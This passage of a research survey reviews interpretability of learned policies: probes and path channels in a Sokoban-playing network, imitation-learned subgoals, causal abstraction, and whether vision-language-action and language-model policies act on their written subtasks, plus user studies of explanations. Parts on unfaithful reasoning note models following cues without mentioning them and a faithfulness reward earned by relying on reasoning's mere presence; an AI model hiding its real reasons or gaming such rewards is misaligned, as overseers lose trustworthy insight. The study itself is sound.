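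Another experiment is harder to explain as disruption. In 200 further levels, a box stands at the entrance to a corridor, next to a target. Pushing it onto that target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved none of these levels without extra time, but most of them with it. Edits encoding that the agent would enter the corridor, or would push the box out of the way, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

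In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used a network of the same design but tested it on standard hard levels. They measured how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended. Their "best case" counts an edit as successful if it works for at least one alternative direction without getting a box stuck.

| What the probe reads | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
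|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box to leave a square | 0.86 | 49% | 83% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 0.72 | 7% | 21% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 0.74 | 6% | 15% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 0.54 | 5% | 13% |

The result for box directions supports Bush and colleagues. The probe could also predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Edits to the agent's own direction worked 7% of the time here, compared with at least 90% in the handmade levels, probably because those levels were designed so that the agent's path was the main thing to decide. On ordinary levels the agent moves mostly to push boxes, so its path seems to follow from the plan for the boxes. The agent also tended to resist edits that would get a box stuck, and it usually returned to a better plan once the edits stopped.

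### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced part of the computation through the weights. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. In one of them, a high value on a square means that a box there will move right. Reading such a channel requires no trained probe.

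They tested this by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers, they also erased a random 37 path channels, which lowered it by 41.3%. Direct edits to the box channels changed the action as intended 86% of the time, and edits to the agent channels did so 53% of the time. The best-case figures for the earlier probes were 83% and 21%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had mixed channels that affect the network's behavior with others that are only correlated with them, which is an example of how decoding can mislead.

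The network's weights build a route in four stages:

1. Some weights activate path channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Others extend each route by a square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend routes carry these values back along a blocked route and erase it.
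4. If two routes leave the same box in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked the fourth stage by removing the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, after which both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the same kinds of extension and suppression in four other networks they trained separately.

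According to the 2025 study, the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route joins the box to the target first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer route. They also found that the strength of a route's activations doesn't reflect its length. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network gave each plan a value and picked the best. Saying that the agent compared two routes and chose the shorter one would therefore usually predict the right route but misdescribe the computation.

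### Is "push this box to that target" a unit?

The only information that steers the agent well describes moves on single squares. A person who sees the arrows joins them into "push this box to that target", but the network may not represent that subgoal at all. The last two rows of the earlier table come closest to testing this. Probes could often identify which box or target came next, but changing either one inside the network steered the agent as intended only about 5% of the time on average. So there is no good evidence that the network first selects a box and a target and then works out a route between them.

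This doesn't rule out such a variable. Steering with the probe for the agent's own direction worked almost as badly, but editing the channels directly raised the success rate from 21% to 53%. Someone might similarly find a better way to edit the choice of box or target.

The circuit shows why the network may not need a hierarchy. A target starts the backward half of a route, and other signals from the target stop the route from growing past it. The target works much like a subgoal because it sets where the route ends. But the pairing of a box with a target seems to exist only as the chain of squares between them. To change that pairing, we may have to edit many squares, whereas in a hierarchical policy we could change the subgoal by replacing one input.

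The network can also keep subtasks in order. Suppose one box must move right across a square now, and another must move down across the same square later. Taufeeque and colleagues found that separate long-term channels store the later move until the first box has passed, then activate the short-term channels for that move. An explanation such as "first this box, then that one" can therefore match something in the network, even without a list of subtasks.

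We don't know how far these findings extend beyond Sokoban. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence in a small version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network without memory, but say it is still open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban suits this kind of analysis because the network can represent its plan square by square on an internal copy of the board, whereas a network that controls a robot's joints has no such map for researchers to read.

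### Subgoals learned by imitation

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) found more recognisable subgoals, but in networks that learned by imitation. They recorded expert agents that visited coloured places in a set order while avoiding walls and places of the wrong colour. Some agents moved through a grid, and others were simulated four-legged robots. A sequence model then learned to predict each agent's next action and observation from what had happened so far. The recordings contained no rewards or subgoal labels.

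The model could better predict an agent's next action by inferring the subgoal the agent was heading toward. In the grid world, linear probes could decode this subgoal from the model's activations, and their predictions became more confident as the agent's movements gave more evidence. This shows that the model represented the goals of the agents it was imitating, but not that a policy trained only on reward would form such goals.

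Kobayashi and colleagues then trained one controller per subgoal, supplying the true subgoal at each step. A controller is a matrix U that changes the activations e at one layer to e + Ue, while the rest of the model stays fixed. The researchers then gave the model longer tasks, with subgoals in orders that neither the model nor the controllers had seen. The model solved these tasks at a high rate when they switched on the right controllers in the right order.

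A controller worked best near the middle of the model, although probes could read the subgoal from about the middle to the last layer. This is probably because the model needs several layers to turn a subgoal into an action. Suppose that in our grid world the subgoal "key" is present halfway through a network, and the later layers use it to work out "left". If we change "key" to "door" halfway through, those layers can still work out "right". At the last layer a probe may still find "key", but the network has already computed "left", so it is too late to change the subgoal there.

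These results show that the model can follow subgoals, but it is less clear how much of the skill comes from the controllers, since they were trained with rewards for producing the right behaviour. The controllers also succeed when subgoals come in new orders and when tasks are longer, which suggests that they rely on skills the model already has. Training the same controllers on a network with random weights would help test this.

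Another experiment removed the subgoal labels. A second network, the metacontroller, had to generate the controllers and determine when to switch between them. During training it received the whole recorded sequence, including future steps. Its switches matched the true subgoal changes almost perfectly. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the sequence model and the metacontroller together instead of fixing the sequence model first, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and never again. This is good evidence that imitation had already organised the sequence model's activations around the subgoals.

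The subgoals also helped with learning new tasks. When the model explored one action at a time, it had about a one in a million chance of completing a new task, and ordinary reinforcement learning failed, but a policy that chose among the metacontroller's longer actions learned the tasks. However, the researchers built these tasks out of subgoals and caution that the setting was controlled, so the method may work less well on tasks without such clear parts.

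### Testing a complete subtask model

The experiments so far tested individual variables. Causal abstraction is a formal way to test whether a whole algorithm, such as a subtask model, describes a network. It requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables under which changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

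For the grid world, the algorithm could have two steps:

1. Set the subgoal to "key" if the agent has no key and the door is shut, "door" if it has the key and the door is shut, and "exit" if the door is open.
2. Take the next action on a shortest route to the subgoal.

Suppose we think a group of activations holds the subgoal. An interchange intervention copies those activations from one run, the source, into another, the base.

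| Run | Agent's position | Holds the key? | Subgoal | Action according to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | middle of the top row | no | key | left |
| Source | bottom right corner | yes | door | up |
| Base with the source's subgoal | middle of the top row | no | door | right |

If the network now outputs "right", it has combined the new subgoal with the old position, as the algorithm predicts. "Left" would mean the edit had no effect, and "up" would suggest we had copied the source's action instead of its subgoal. Repeating this for many pairs of runs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

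The wall-follower would probably fail this test, because changing a supposed subgoal in its network should not make it turn toward the door. But the result depends on how we are allowed to search for the activations that hold the subgoal.

### Can a flexible map fit any algorithm?

A variable may be spread over many activations, so researchers often train a map to locate it. Most use linear maps, which can only form weighted sums of activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, a perfect one exists between any network and any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that the network solves the task, that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that for every possible output, each layer has some setting that produces it.

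The proof works because such a map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complex map can compute what the algorithm would do with it, then find activations that make the later layers produce that output. In the grid world, a map like this could find a "subgoal" even in the wall-follower. The proof would require only that the wall-follower and the algorithm give the same actions on the inputs we consider, which they do in the original episode.

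Sutter and colleagues also showed that a computer can learn such maps in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must name Juana. The algorithm picks the answer by checking the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm's interchange accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

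One reply is to allow only simple maps. With linear maps, accuracy approached 100% only in the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's own progress. But this restriction assumes that networks store their variables linearly, and some evidence suggests they don't always. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task, so they too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

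A second reply is that a real explanation should also work in new cases. The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that one can learn it from limited data and use it elsewhere. When Sutter and colleagues tested a learned map on names that it hadn't seen in training, its accuracy was low. One could test a subtask model in a similar way, by training the map on some rooms and testing it in rooms with a different layout.

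This objection applies much less to the Sokoban results. The one-square probes have only 160 weights, and the researchers read the path channels directly, without a learned map. Kobayashi and colleagues' controllers are linear, and they worked in new combinations. But none of these studies tested a full subtask model of the kind described here, with every variable and every connection between them.

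### Several explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether more than one explanation can pass such tests. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check almost all of its possible explanations.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answer without the rest. They found 85 perfect circuits, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They then started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms fit perfectly, with a total of 159 mappings onto the network. Together, the two searches gave more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

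The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The practical reply is that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. This is reasonable when we only want to steer a box around a wall. It is less helpful when two explanations make the same predictions in every test so far but different ones in a new situation, as with the agents that fetched keys.

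Méloux and colleagues also discuss stricter criteria, which would require an explanation either to account for the whole network and justify leaving any part out, or to pass several kinds of test. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training on several tasks may help, because the number of explanations fell when one network had to learn up to four logic gates at once. An agent that must handle many different tasks might similarly have fewer competing explanations.

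The networks in these experiments are extremely small. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to large models, but they argue that anyone who expects it to disappear should show why. The Sokoban network has about 1.3 million parameters, far too many for an exhaustive search. The account of its path channels has passed several kinds of test, including erasing channels, editing them and changing the weights, but we don't know how many other accounts would pass them too.

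## Do policies that state their next subtask act on it?

Finding anything like a subgoal in the Sokoban network took probes, edits and a close study of its weights. Some newer policies write their next subtask in plain words before they act, but reading those words doesn't show whether the action depends on them.

Many of these policies control robots. Engineers build them by further training a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to output robot actions. The result is a vision-language-action model (VLA). It takes camera images and an instruction and outputs a short sequence of motor commands called an action chunk. Other policies of this kind are language models that act through text, for example by deciding whether to speak in a conversation.

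### From a sentence to a motor command

*π0.5* (2025) describes a VLA from Physical Intelligence that controls mobile robots with arms. At each step, it first predicts a subtask in words, such as "pick up the cutting board", and then predicts an action chunk based on that subtask. It is therefore a hierarchical policy that uses one model for both levels. Older agents with language-labelled skills also passed words to a lower level, but they chose those words from a short fixed list.

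Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, explain how the words reach the motors in π0.5 and several similar systems:

1. The backbone, which is the vision-language model, reads the images and the instruction and writes the text piece by piece.
2. A second network, the action expert, starts with a chunk of random numbers.
3. The action expert refines these numbers into motor commands over several rounds. At every layer, it can read the backbone's activations for the images, the instruction and the text.

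The action expert therefore receives the subtask as activations for each word, alongside those for the images, rather than as a single command. Training determines how much each activation affects its output.

π0.5 is fine-tuned on examples of both subtask labels and actions, so both levels learn by imitation. Other VLAs add reinforcement learning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a model first imitates annotated demonstrations and is then rewarded for good results, such as a driving path close to an expert's. This reward scores the action and affects the text only indirectly, so a policy can get a high reward even if its text is unrelated to what it does. The paper compares a driving model's outputs on 200 scenes before and after this reinforcement learning. The model's paths often improved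 even when a human annotator found the text unchanged or worse.

### Three relations between text and action

Suppose the agent in the grid world writes its subtask before each step. It stands in the middle of the top row without the key, writes "fetch the key" and steps left. The door is to the right. We can replace the agent's text with "open the door" or delete it.

| Relation | Do text and action match in ordinary runs? | Step after the swap | Step after deletion |
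|---|---|---|---|
| The action depends on the text | usually | right | may change |
| Both depend on a shared hidden state | usually | left | left |
| The text is ignored and has no link to the action | only by coincidence | left | left |

To distinguish the last two rows, we would have to edit the activations from which the network produces the text, rather than the text itself. If the text and the action share a hidden state, this edit should change both.

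Real policies can mix these relations, because the action expert reads the images as well as the text. A useful test therefore changes the text and measures whether the action changes in the direction the new text implies. As with edits to activations, the test also needs a control, such as meaningless text of the same length.

### Policies that follow their text

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning that a driving model writes before it chooses a navigation command. With its own reasoning, the model had an F1 score of 72.14%. When they substituted a fixed text that didn't match the scene, the score fell to 11.84%. It fell almost as far, to 16.80%, when they randomly reversed the direction words in the model's own text. The second result makes it unlikely that unfamiliar input alone caused the drop.

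The same edits had much less effect when the model had to plan a path to a target. The average error rose from 1.83 metres to 2.00 with the mismatched text and 1.88 with the reversed directions. These increases of 9% and 3% are small next to the collapse in navigation, although Lin and colleagues call the degradation comparable. Their measure of the text's contribution shows the same contrast. Blanking out the text made the correct navigation command about six times less likely on average, and the correct path only about 9% less likely. So this model hardly depends on its text when planning a path, although it does when choosing a navigation command.

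Language-model agents can also follow their written reasoning when it conflicts with the evidence in their prompt. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the agent gave an average probability of 60–67% to the action that matched the reasoning and 13–17% to the action that matched the prompt.

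Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, found that Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model for driving, responds to corrections to its reasoning text. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model's text referred to the green light for traffic going straight and included an instruction to accelerate. When the researchers replaced this with text about the arrow, the planned path slowed toward a stop, and its error fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02.

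They then trained a separate model to predict, as the policy writes, whether the text will turn out wrong, and if so to steer the next words. An AI judge rated 90.0% of the steered texts correct, compared with 75.9% without steering. On 300 simulated drives where the original policy had strayed far from the reference path, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Repeating drives that had gone badly would be expected to bring some improvement, but that alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Another method, which picked the best of four complete texts, left the collision rate at 15.3%.

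### Policies that do as well without reading it

A policy can also benefit from learning to write subtasks without using them when it acts. Lu and colleagues trained three versions of the same policy on each of several benchmarks. In the first, the action expert can read the subtask text that the backbone writes. In the second, TacitVLA, the backbone learns to write this text, but the action expert can't read what the backbone is currently writing. The third version never learns to write subtask text.

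| Task | Can read its current text | TacitVLA | Never learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop tasks with altered conditions (success) | 73.5% | 72.9% | 67.6% |
| Simulated driving (score) | 52.3% | 52.5% | 46.4% |
| Pressing a button a set number of times (success) | 73.3% | 74.3% | 7.7% |

On the tabletop and driving tasks, learning to write the text improved the backbone's activations, and the action expert benefited from those activations directly. This is the shared-hidden-state relation, and TacitVLA's design guarantees it. Editing the model's current text cannot change its current action because the text does not feed into the action, though the text could still describe the action well.

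Button pressing is different because each subtask is added to a list that the policy reads before later decisions. The list is its only record of how many times it has pressed the button. TacitVLA's action therefore depends on the subtasks it wrote earlier but not on the one it is currently writing, so a test that edited the latest subtask and measured only the next action would miss the effect.

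The equal scores show that engineers can remove the policy's access to its text without losing performance. Removing it also saves time. On the tabletop tasks, TacitVLA took 147 milliseconds to produce an action, while the version that waits for its text took 495. But the equal scores don't show that the version with access to its text ignored it, because that version might follow the text closely and do no better as a result.

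Lin and colleagues made their driving model choose the command first and explain it afterwards. Its F1 score was 74.50%, compared with 72.14% when it reasoned first and 73.49% when it didn't reason at all. But an explanation written after the decision is post-hoc, even when the policy writes it, because it can't have influenced that decision. A reader who saw only the text and the action couldn't tell which the model produced first.

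### When "release" closes the gripper

DeepThinkVLA controls a simulated robot arm and writes its reasoning before every chunk of ten actions. The action generator receives this text as input, and DeepThinkVLA's training included reinforcement learning intended to make the actions depend more on the text.

Karnik and colleagues compared each stated intention to grasp or release with the movement of the gripper during the next chunk. The gripper moved in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases and in the opposite direction in 14.9%. In the other 76.1%, it moved no more than 2 millimetres. The 9.0% probably understates how often the policy follows its stated intention, because the arm may need more than ten actions to reach an object, or may already be holding it. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way. After a stated intention to release, the gripper closed in 23.7% of cases and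 opened in 8.7%.

They then replaced the text and ran the same 100 episodes each time.

| Text given to the action generator | Task success | Edited chunks with a different gripper command |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% | – |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
| Stated actions reversed, such as "grasp" to "release" | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 10 percentage points. Changing the policy's text altered about a fifth of the gripper commands, so the policy doesn't ignore the text completely. But reversing the stated action changed no more commands than replacing the text with gibberish did. The text seems to affect the gripper without determining what it does. Counting changed actions alone would have wrongly suggested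 that the policy acts on what the text says.

Steering the text gave a similar result. The share of correct claims about whether the arm was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success stayed at about 78%. Over 1,509 episodes, steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

However, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found that changing the object names in DeepThinkVLA's text lowered its success rate from 97.3% to 76.5% on tasks where language alone determines the goal, and by 3 to 6 percentage points on other tasks. Both studies' results could be explained if the policy uses its text to decide which object to approach when the image doesn't determine this, but not to decide when to close the gripper. In that case, the text "pick up the bowl" would be better evidence of which object the policy will approach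 than of when it will grasp it.

### Training a policy to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues tried to make the text more faithful during training. Their driving policy writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre such as "lane keeping". It then outputs 24 points that mark its path over the next six seconds. They define two kinds of faithfulness:

- **Mechanistic faithfulness** requires each part of the text to cause the next and the last part to cause the path, with no other route from the image to the path. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the path must turn right.
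- **Behavioural faithfulness** requires the image, the text and the path to be consistent with one another, which an observer can judge without intervening.

In symbols, let o be the observation, z₁ to z_K the parts of the text, and a the action. A policy is mechanistically faithful if, for every part k and every replacement z′,

p(a | do(z_k = z′), o, z_<k) = E[p(a | z_K)]

Here "do" marks an intervention, z_<k stands for the earlier parts, and the average on the right is over the later parts that follow from z′. The right-hand side omits the observation because the final part of the text must contain everything the path depends on. This standard is extremely strict, since a path that depended only on the words "turn right" couldn't fit the curve of a particular road. Foutter and colleagues' own policy reads the image when it produces the path.

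They consider mechanistic faithfulness impractical to optimise directly, because checking it requires interventions on the text. Instead, they check five pairs for consistency: the image and the description, the description and the justification, the justification and the manoeuvre, the manoeuvre and the path, and the justification and the path. They argue that a mechanistically faithful policy must pass all five checks, but that a policy can pass them and still compute its path in some other way.

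Even the first half of this argument needs the extra assumption that each part follows sensibly from the one before. Suppose a policy describes a stopped van that isn't there and swerves because of that description. The text caused the swerve, so the policy may be mechanistically faithful, yet it fails the check against the image. A consistency score therefore partly measures whether the text is true.

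The training objective combines driving and consistency:

maximise E[−ADE + Σ λ log c(u, v)], summed over the five pairs (u, v)

ADE is the average distance between the policy's path and an expert's, λ sets the weight of each pair, and c(u, v) is the probability of consistency estimated by a critic called Pinocchio. Because of the logarithm, a single pair with a low probability can greatly reduce the sum. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum of the logarithms is about −0.5, but it drops to about −5.0 if one of them falls to 0.01.

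Pinocchio learned from labels by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87–95% of cases, depending on the pair. The driving policy learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement. Gemini also wrote the reasoning for the imitation stage, after seeing the path the car had taken. The policy's first examples of reasoning were therefore post-hoc explanations by another model, like the summaries of recorded behaviour described earlier.

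The table shows results on about 20,000 scenarios from Germany. The training data came from the United States.

| Reward after imitation | ADE | Consistent overall | Justification fits path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Path only | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Similarity to the expert's reasoning and path | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Path and Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Compared with the path-only reward, training with Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points and path error by about 4%. But Gemini supplied the critic's labels and also judged the final results, so some of the gain in consistency may come from learning to match Gemini's judgments.

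The results also don't show whether the stated manoeuvre causes the path, because the evaluation covered only texts that the policies wrote themselves. It didn't test whether the path would turn right if someone changed the manoeuvre to "turn right". One comparison method came closer to such a test by rewarding the policy when its path became less likely under text for a different manoeuvre. Only 43.9% of that policy's outputs were consistent, hardly more than with the path-only reward. Training on such interventions at scale may be impractical, but the experiments with Alpamayo and DeepThinkVLA show that researchers can use them to test a finished policy.

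Foutter and colleagues ran one intervention, in which Gemini added hazards, such as a fallen cyclist, to the images of 66 scenes and judged whether the text and the path both responded appropriately. The policy trained with Pinocchio succeeded in 7.6% of scenes, 1.6 times the rate of Alpamayo 1.5, but that is about five scenes against three, too few to establish a difference. The test also can't show whether the path depends on the text or both depend on a shared hidden state, because a new cyclist in the image could change both without the text affecting the path.

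### Better reasons without greater faithfulness

Researchers had similar doubts about language models before they had them about robot policies. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) reviews evidence from question answering, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). Models have followed misleading cues without mentioning them, kept their answers after researchers cut or corrupted their reasoning, and encoded an answer before they began to reason in writing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. If that continues, more capable policies may have less need to write a subtask down before acting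 on it.

*Why2Speak* tests how reinforcement learning affects stated reasons. Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, follows a group conversation and repeatedly decides whether to speak or stay silent. It should speak in about 13% of cases, for example to correct a factual error or define a term. Without written reasoning, the untrained model spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, it spoke at 23% of those moments, but it also stayed silent at 58% of the moments when it should have spoken.

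Mendi and Bent then trained the reasoning model with two different rewards. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise. The faithfulness reward was

r = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

where dep is 1 if the model's decision after its full reasoning differs from its decision after a shortened version, and 0 otherwise. A separate language model classified the reason stated in each text, and they compared it with the kind of help the conversation had been written to need. The two agreed in 37.8% of cases before training, 42.5% with the accuracy reward and 47.4% with the faithfulness reward.

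This apparent progress concerns whether the stated reason is correct, not whether it drove the decision. To look for an internal reason, Mendi and Bent trained probes and applied them to the 80 to 90 cases per model in which the stated reason was wrong. After the untrained model had finished reasoning, the probe's answer matched the stated reason in 40% of these cases and the correct one in 20%. But by then the activations contained information from the text the model had just written, so the probe may only have recovered the stated reason from that information.

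Before the reasoning began, the probe matched the stated reason in 26% of cases and the correct one in 35%. After training with the faithfulness reward, the figures were 29% and 37%, so there was still no sign that the model already had an internal reason that it then stated. The model trained for accuracy was a partial exception, since its probe matched the stated reason in 51% of cases before the reasoning began and the correct one in 20%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

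The labels are also unreliable. When two people classified the stated reasons in 120 texts, they chose the same category only 38% of the time, so a rise of a few percentage points could easily be noise.

Editing the text gave clearer evidence. Cutting the untrained model's reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the usual format, so the 27.7% figure overstates how much the missing half mattered. The 12.6-percentage-point gap is better evidence that the content matters, because it shows how much the real first half of the reasoning helped to preserve the original decision.

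Gaps ranged from 6 to 11 points in three training runs with the faithfulness reward and from −7 to 11 in three with the accuracy reward. None exceeded the gap in the untrained model. Mendi and Bent suggest that the faithfulness reward was at fault. A model received it whenever cutting the reasoning short changed the decision, so it could earn the reward by depending on the presence of a block of reasoning, regardless of its content.

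## Do subtask explanations help people understand a policy?

People like explanations that show where an agent is going, and in one survey the best of these explanations also helped people identify the agent's goal. But no study appears to have tested whether people understand a learned policy better from explanations of its subtasks than from explanations of its individual actions. Most user studies measure something other than understanding, and those that only ask for opinions can make a poor explanation look good.

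### What user studies measure

Many explanation methods have never been tested with users. Towers reviewed 43 papers on explainable reinforcement learning and found that only 14 included a study with people. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) distinguishes subjective measures, which record opinions, from objective ones, which have answers researchers can check. The table shows how the main measures apply to the grid-world agent.

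| Measure | Typical question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Are you satisfied with this explanation? | a wrong explanation can satisfy |
| Confidence | How sure are you of your answer? | people can be sure and wrong |
| Next action | Which way will the agent step now? | one step may be easy to guess |
| Better agent | Which of these agents reaches the exit more often? | people can judge skill without knowing the purpose |
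| Goal | Does this agent want the exit, or as many keys as possible? | the answer doesn't reveal the current subtask |
| Next subgoal | What will the agent try to reach next? | the right answer may be unknown |

The last measure suits subtask explanations best. However, Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's "true" subgoal, so researchers may have to label the subgoals by hand. A participant may then give the expected answer just by interpreting the agent the way the researchers do.

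Small details of a question also affect what the answers show. Luss and colleagues asked people which of two goals a Pac-Man agent had, so guessing would have been right half the time. Zhang and colleagues asked people for an agent's next move "according to the explanation", which tests whether they can follow the explanation. People who follow it correctly will give the agent's real move only if the explanation is right.

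### Ratings of skill and plan videos

Towers asked 26 university students to rate five kinds of explanation for agents playing three Atari games. Three kinds used video: a clip from a similar moment in the agent's past, a clip of the skill it was currently using, and a plan explanation, which added a written description to the skill clip. The other two were saliency maps. On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated their agreement with four statements, including "From the explanation, I understand how the agent works."

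Plan explanations averaged 4.0, similar moments 3.5, skill clips 3.3 and both saliency maps 2.5. When students compared two explanations, they preferred the videos to the saliency maps 83% of the time, and the plan explanations every time. The percentages for individual pairs are all sixths (17%, 33%, 50% and so on), which 26 answers could not produce, so each comparison may rest on far fewer than 26 answers.

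The written description was the only difference between the skill and plan explanations, so people seem to like having the subtask named. It's less clear that they benefit from the division into skills. The clips of similar moments, which involved no skills, had a slightly higher average rating than the skill clips, although the skill clips did better in direct comparisons with saliency maps. The algorithm that found the skills had also done poorly on Towers's own measure of coherence, so students evidently didn't need coherent skills to like the videos.

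One of the survey's four statements was about being able to predict the agent's next action, but participants never had to predict one. Towers acknowledges that the survey therefore measured which explanations people preferred rather than how well the explanations worked.

### Identifying an agent's goal

A later survey, which also appears in Towers's thesis, asked questions whose answers could be checked. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. Energy pills briefly let the player eat the ghosts. One agent earned rewards for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every step it stayed alive, so it tried to lose a life quickly.

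In each question, the 100 participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of an agent's decision, and chose which of four goals the agent had. Everyone answered four questions for each kind of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the table, "confident" includes "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
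|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar past moment | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Summary of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

The two explanations that look ahead did best, while the other two scored close enough to the 25% expected from guessing that the difference could be luck. But the reward summary, which came from temporal reward decomposition, did better mostly because of one agent. With this summary, people identified the agent that tried to lose a life about half the time, and it was the only agent with negative expected rewards. They identified each of the other three only 27–31% of the time. Only the video clearly beat guessing for every goal, with scores from about 41% to 69%.

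Some of the errors suggest that people expect agents to have sensible goals. People given a description of the next action chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, although each was the correct answer 100 times. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Differences in average confidence across participants accounted for only about 2.5% of the variation in accuracy (r = 0.159). Confident answers were somewhat more reliable with the video, but with the description of the next action, people were right in only 21% of the 48 answers they were very confident about. They also reported understanding that description almost as well as the video, despite a gap of 24 percentage points in accuracy. Ratings alone would have ranked the description second and the reward summary last.

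This is good evidence against relying on ratings, but it provides little evidence about subtasks because the survey left out the skill and plan explanations. The successful video only shows what the agent did after a similar moment. The survey also had no group that watched ordinary recordings of the agent, so we can't tell how much choosing a similar moment helped. Towers and colleagues note that some participants found the instructions confusing, and that the survey had no attention checks after the introductory questions.

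### Reward bars and policy summaries

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested one-step explanations more thoroughly. They assigned 124 people with no training in AI to four groups. One group saw reward decomposition bars, one for each type of reward the agent expected from an action. Another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

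The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and chose one of four objects to attack at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted each choice before seeing it and reading the explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. Those who saw the bars, with or without the maps, also did significantly better than those who didn't. The bars helped some people find a flaw in the agent, which predicted large penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. This happened because Sarsa's values still counted the agent's random attacks during training. Eight participants noticed this excessive caution, and all of them had seen the bars.

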